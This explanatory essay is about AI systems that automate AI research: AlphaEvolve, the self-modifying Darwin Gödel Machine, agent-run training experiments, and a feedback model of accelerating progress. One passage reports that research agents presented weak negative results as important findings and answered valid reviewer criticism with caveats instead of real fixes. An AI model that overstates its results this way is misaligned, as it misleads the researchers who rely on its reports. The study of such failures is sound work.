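The Gemini result means that a language model has helped to speed up its own training. But AlphaEvolve only changed how the chip divides up the multiplications, so the network learns by the same rule as before. The 1% saving is also small, since researchers have cut training time by that much about every four days, on average, since 2019. Speeding up the same part further could save only about 5% of the original training time in total, because a 1.23-fold speedup that saves 1% implies that the part originally took about 5%.

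AlphaEvolve also saved engineering time by cutting the tuning of that multiplication code from months of work to days. A year later, Google DeepMind, which sells the system, claimed in *AlphaEvolve* (2026) that engineers regularly use it when designing AI chips, and that it took two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken months. The post also claims that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers while improving the model's quality.

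Random search was a useful baseline for architecture search. The nearest equivalent here is to give the language model the same starting program every time, so it can't build on earlier successes. Novikov and colleagues tried this on two mathematical problems and got clearly worse results. Results were also worse when they removed background information from the model's input or, on the matrix problem, used only a small model. So both the evolutionary loop and the model's knowledge contributed, at least on those problems. Novikov and colleagues didn't repeat these comparisons for the work on Google's infrastructure.

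People contribute through the scoring program. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. Someone also has to know that a problem is worth solving and that a program can score the answers.

AlphaEvolve's approach doesn't depend on Google's models or code. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. With equal budgets, it also beat two other open-source systems on six of nine.

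### An agent that rewrites its own code

AlphaEvolve improves whatever code its user marks. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that tries to improve its own code. Clune is one of the paper's senior authors. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change helps. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

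The first agent was a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

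After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. By then it could view and edit parts of a file instead of whole files, and could make several attempts and have a model choose the best. It performed about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people and checked by the benchmark's organisers, but not as well as the leading private agents.

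Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon slowed, so having improved agents do the later programming helped. When the system kept only its latest working version, one bad change made further progress harder. Twice in the best agent's ancestry, an agent scored lower than its parent, and without an archive the system might have lost what those agents contributed.

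SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" that September. The first and last agents used the same model on the same problems, so these flaws don't explain the whole improvement, but they make the 50% score hard to interpret.

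Results on a second benchmark, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, provide some independent support. An agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot problems, twice as many as the first agent. The evolved agent's code also worked with another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. In a separate run on Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 problems used in the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of its apparent improvement therefore came from luck or a good fit to those 50 problems.

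The search improved the harness around the language model, while the model's weights and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. Changing the harness can matter a great deal, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, but it leaves the most important parts of the design unchanged. Zhang and colleagues would like an agent to rewrite its own training code as well, but left this for later because training a large model takes so much computation. Even without such training, one run took about two weeks.

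*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes a later system, Hyperagents (2026), as making both agents and the procedure for modifying them editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform.

Other projects let agents change how a network learns. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes two of them in its survey of experiments. In Karpathy's Autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small transformer and tests the result. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, agents used by the company Prime Intellect reportedly beat the human baseline.

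Muon first attracted attention in the speedrun, and DeepSeek has since used it to train a model with 1.6 trillion weights. A learning rule that wins in short, small runs can therefore win in huge ones too, but the larger runs needed extra engineering. *Motif 3* reports that some values inside attention grew too large under Muon, so its developers added a step that shrinks them. DeepSeek prevented the same problem by rescaling the inputs to attention. An agent that tested its ideas only in the speedrun might never have encountered this problem.

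### How this differs from evolution

Descriptions of AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine use terms from evolution. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says that AlphaEvolve's language model "mutates" programs and that its evaluator is the fitness function. But unlike biological mutations, which occur regardless of whether they help, the model's changes draw on what it has learned from a vast amount of human code and writing about code. The outer loop therefore gets its suggestions from a model that an inner loop produced.

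Using a language model to suggest changes gets around Byrnes's argument that an outer loop receives too little information to design anything complicated. Picking the best of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 new agents conveys log₂(80) bits, or about 6, which is too few to specify a new editing tool. Most of the information in that tool came from what the language model already knew, and some came from the failure logs, which contain far more information than a score. The scores were needed only to choose which suggestions to keep and build on.

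An agent that reads its failure logs and proposes a remedy is doing what an engineer does, which blurs the line between human design and automated search. Much of the knowledge it uses also comes from engineers. When a model suggests replacing Adam with AdamW, people deserve the credit for AdamW even though a program suggested it.

The results can also be readable. Here is the rule that AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres:

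score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Here c is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 4 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 cores and 8 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 cores and 32 gigabytes free, m is 0.125 and the score is about −4.9. The job therefore goes to the first machine, because putting it on the second would leave 28 gigabytes of memory with only 2 cores to use it.

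Google's engineers preferred this formula to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because they could understand and debug it. It also avoids the run-time penalty that Byrnes expects from algorithms hidden inside networks. Nobody can fully explain why the language model produced the formula, but people can check the formula without knowing that.

### How much AI research AI can do

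In all of these searches, people wrote the scoring program. Doing AI research from start to finish also means choosing a question and deciding what would count as an answer.

The highest figures for automation come from AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. The 26% figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the progress, because the work it led may not include the most important decisions.

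Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models' success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic describes reproducing results as a prerequisite for original research, which is fair, since a model that reproduces a result doesn't have to come up with the experiment.

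Faster programming doesn't speed up research by the same amount. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the bottleneck at Anthropic has moved to people reviewing the code. The company calls this an example of *Amdahl's law*. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. If programming takes 30% of a project's time, then even instant programming makes the project only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast.

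Kirgis and colleagues tested the rest of the research process. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on language models, and further credit for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

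The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents' initial ideas were close to those of the human researchers, but they tested them on small datasets they had assembled themselves and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the language-model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the papers, often correctly, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

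Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. More capable models have come out since. Ordinary peer review may not be a better test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

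Agents were good at improving a score but poor at deciding what to measure, when to give up on an idea and whether a result mattered. In terms of the two loops, they can search a space D for designs with a high score S, but they still have trouble choosing a worthwhile D and S. That might change quickly, but until it does, AI research will be easiest to automate where a short experiment can show whether an idea worked, as in the speedrun.

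### Whether the feedback sustains itself

If AI systems improve the methods that produce AI systems, progress might keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when that would happen. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms, and suppose that A rises by 1% while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. The rate of new improvements then changes in two ways:

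- It changes by r% directly, because existing ideas can make further ones easier or harder to find.
- AI systems become q% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability raises the rate by p%.

Progress accelerates without further inputs if

r + p × q > 1

The threshold is 1 because A's percentage growth increases only if the rate of improvement grows faster than A itself. In traditional industries r is well below 1 because good ideas get harder to find. Suppose r is 0.3, q is 0.5 and p is 0.8. The total is 0.7, so progress would gradually slow unless companies added people or computing power. If AI became twice as useful for research and p rose to 1.6, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up.

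Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated, using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point would multiply productivity by 2.4, compared with 4 for a 15% gain.

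The 9% figure depends on uncertain reports, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true value has been rising. Even if it passes 15%, a shortage of chips for experiments or of people to make decisions could lower it again. In their model, research can accelerate before it is fully automated, and might not accelerate even then. The estimate suggests that AI makes research faster, but that keeping up today's pace of progress still takes more people, computing power or both.

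### Clune, Byrnes and artificial engineers

Clune can claim some of this as support. Programs now improve code that Google uses every day, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is an explicit step towards his AI-generating algorithms. But he forecast that learned designs would replace hand-made ones, and hand-made designs still dominate in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DiscoRL and Lion are the best evidence that searches can find good learning rules, but DeepSeek used neither. AlphaEvolve's reported savings at Google come mostly from running existing methods more efficiently.

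Byrnes was therefore closer to right about who has designed the leading systems so far. His description of programmers who diagnose a failure and test a remedy also fits the agents that now edit training code. If these agents take over AI research, they will still be doing engineering, so his argument against evolution-like search will hold, but people will not be writing the learning algorithm as he predicted.

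Their debate combined the question of whether people or programs do the designing with that of whether the designer works by insight or by trial and error. Evolution and AutoML-Zero relied on blind variation, while human engineers use insight, so answering one question seemed to answer the other. Search steered by a language model separates the two questions, so Clune could be right that programs will take over the designing, and Byrnes could also be right that designing needs understanding.

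Byrnes also expected people to understand a learning algorithm that engineers had built, but they might not understand one built by artificial engineers. The data-centre formula is a single line that anyone can check. A training program that agents have changed ten thousand times might be too large for any person to understand, even if each line is readable. Anthropic's engineers already have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.
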